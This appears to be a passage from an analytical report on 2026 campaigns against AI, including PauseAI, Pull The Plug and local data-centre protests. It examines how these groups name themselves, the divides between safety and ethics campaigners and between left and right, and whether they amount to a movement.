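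The coalition complains on its website that "a handful of corporations" wants to decide everyone's future, and sums up the contest as "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." But it is an alliance of professionals. Its members include the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, and a research group at Oxford University, and no protest group sits on its steering committee. Its stated aim is "safe, democratized, and fair" AI, which is different from slower AI, and one of its five areas of work is designing AI systems of its own.

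Some activists would count the coalition as an opponent. One of the five organisations on its steering committee is Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that vandals have written "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on Mila's walls. The vandals do not seem to have cared whether Mila works on safer AI. Few campaigners would defend the vandalism, but it shows that critics of AI find it harder to agree on who their allies are than to agree that something is wrong.

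### What they call themselves

Campaigners have no agreed name for their side. Journalists often write "anti-AI", but many of the people it describes reject the label. Pull The Plug says "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI", and Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer made the same point about the placards at the February march. Another marcher told Transformer that he was "not a luddite" but did not want to promote the extinction of humanity. "AI safety movement" doesn't fit everyone either, because safety is not the main demand of, for example, an illustrator whose pictures a company has copied.

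In the United States, the word "human" is becoming the nearest thing the campaigners have to a shared name. Humans First, Humans in Control, Team Human and the Pro-Human coalition all use it, and Irreplaceable's supporters have carried signs reading "Humans Are Irreplaceable". The word is broad enough for conservatives, nurses and computer scientists to use, but AI executives could also call themselves pro-human, so it doesn't set the campaigners apart.

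A strong identity is easier to find within a single group. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who paused her astrophysics studies to campaign because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped organise its emergency protest in September. Miller credits social events with keeping people in PauseAI for months and years. Diani's test requires loyalty that extends beyond one organisation. Lurken is a better example of this than Rehman because she has helped start groups for two causes and wants their supporters on the same march.

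Outsiders may be helping to give campaigners a common identity, for example when American officials warn of "anti-tech" extremism. Being grouped together by the authorities can make people feel that they have something in common, but there is little sign yet that a resident fighting a data centre in Indiana sees PauseAI as part of the same side.

### How far apart safety and ethics campaigners still are

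The leaders of the two camps are much friendlier than they were in 2023. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's head, told the crowd at the February march that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides", and that nobody had to choose between the harms AI does now and "less likely but very serious" ones in the future.

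Her wording also shows where they still differ, because PauseAI does not think extinction is unlikely. PauseAI UK treats AI's dangers as a single range that gets worse as AI becomes more powerful. Miller calls automation and autonomous weapons very important in their own right, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". People who have lost jobs to AI might object to having their problem described that way. Miller is also wary of weakening PauseAI's message to attract more people, and likes having the main demand in the group's name because it makes this harder.

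Some ethics campaigners think that warnings about extinction help AI companies. In the blog post *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono, who went on the February march, complained of "AI hype from speakers and organisers". In this view, a speaker who tells a crowd that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also advertising it. The blogger called this approach "the worst possible popular front".

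Luccioni and LaCroix make the same case. They point out that executives who warn of catastrophe are also asking for huge investments to build the technology faster than China, and that a product said to threaten civilisation sounds very valuable. They also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from questions about who owns data, who gets the water and who profits.

This is a fair description of why some executives might not mind the warnings, but it does not explain why people with nothing to sell give the same warnings, including Rehman, who has paused her studies. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also gave evidence against the claim that one worry pushes out another. The warnings could still take up time at a march or in a parliament, even if they don't change people's opinions.

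The camps could avoid some of this by working on laws that both want. Miller says PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition for a British law that would make AI companies liable for harm. Such a law would suit both people who fear a rogue superintelligence and people whom a chatbot has already harmed, and they wouldn't have to agree on which problem matters more.

### Left and right

People on the left and right have often signed the same statements about AI but have found it hard to work in the same organisation, as the split in Humans First showed. Most of the partners in Irreplaceable's walkout were progressive groups, including the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE (ICE is the US immigration agency). A Trump voter who opposed a data centre might agree with the walkout's demand but not want to take part.

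Pull The Plug has a similar problem in Britain if it wants to attract conservatives. The blocs it planned for its December march mostly represented left-wing causes, and one of its organisers told Socialist Worker that AI was "extractive capitalism at its worst". This probably helps it recruit experienced left-wing activists. Miller has chosen the opposite approach for PauseAI UK, which tries to stay "strictly non-partisan" by sticking to a single issue and using neutral language. Many of its members had never campaigned before, which he sees as an advantage in reaching people who don't usually go on protests.

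Protesters' politics are most mixed at local protests against data centres, such as the one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where neighbours needed to agree only about one site. A campaign that also asks its supporters to take a position on immigration or capitalism will lose some of them, though those who stay may do more for it.

### Whether writers think a movement exists

Published opinions differ partly because they describe different times. In June 2025, Social Change Lab concluded in Waging Nonviolence that there was no movement, and listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Two of these have clearly changed since. The break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation were the kind of trigger the lab said was missing, and the 2026 elections gave campaigners a political opportunity.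 It is harder to argue that the movement now has a leader like Greta Thunberg, the lab's example, and most protest groups are still short of money.

The lab also wrote that trigger events mostly amplify the message of movements that already exist. PauseAI UK's surge in September fits this well, because the group had spent three years building a website, a name and a list of volunteers, and frightened people could turn to it.

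Even after that surge, some sympathetic writers thought a political movement was still missing. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026), published on 28 September, called for "an organized political movement to counter the AI oligarchs". Its author hoped Americans could show once again that they know how to build great movements against corporate power. This is a higher standard than holding protests, because the movement would have to be able to beat the industry in politics.

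Journalists have been more willing to say that a movement exists, but they describe different ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described an "Anti-AI Movement" of artists and activists concerned about copyright, jobs and creative control. Those are not PauseAI's main concerns. In October, Huck wrote of "grassroots movements" among scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. The plural is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that these groups are in contact with one another.

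Some organisers speak of their movement as unfinished, even though they have a reason to say that they already lead one, since people prefer to join something that is already growing. Irreplaceable told supporters in October, "We're building a movement". Miller calls it PauseAI UK's "fundamental bet" that there *can* be a very large social movement against the risks of advanced AI. He hopes for a march of a million people after some future AI disaster, which is about a thousand times the size of the group's largest march so far.

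Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that opposition to "AI" can hold together, because the word can mean a mathematical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built, and people often switch between these meanings without noticing. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix think that treating all this as a single enemy makes AI seem to have a will of its own and hides the people and companies who decide what to build. They see moratoria on data centres, strikes and copyright lawsuits as better targeted, because each opposes a particular harm.

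People can campaign together even when their target is vague. Environmentalists have done so for decades about whales, car exhaust and nuclear waste, which have no more in common than a chatbot and a surveillance camera. Campaigners against AI can also unite against companies instead of a technology, and most already name the same few. Vagueness is a bigger problem for their demands. People with different systems in mind can march together to demand "Freeze AI", but a legislator who wanted to grant the request would need to know which systems they meant.
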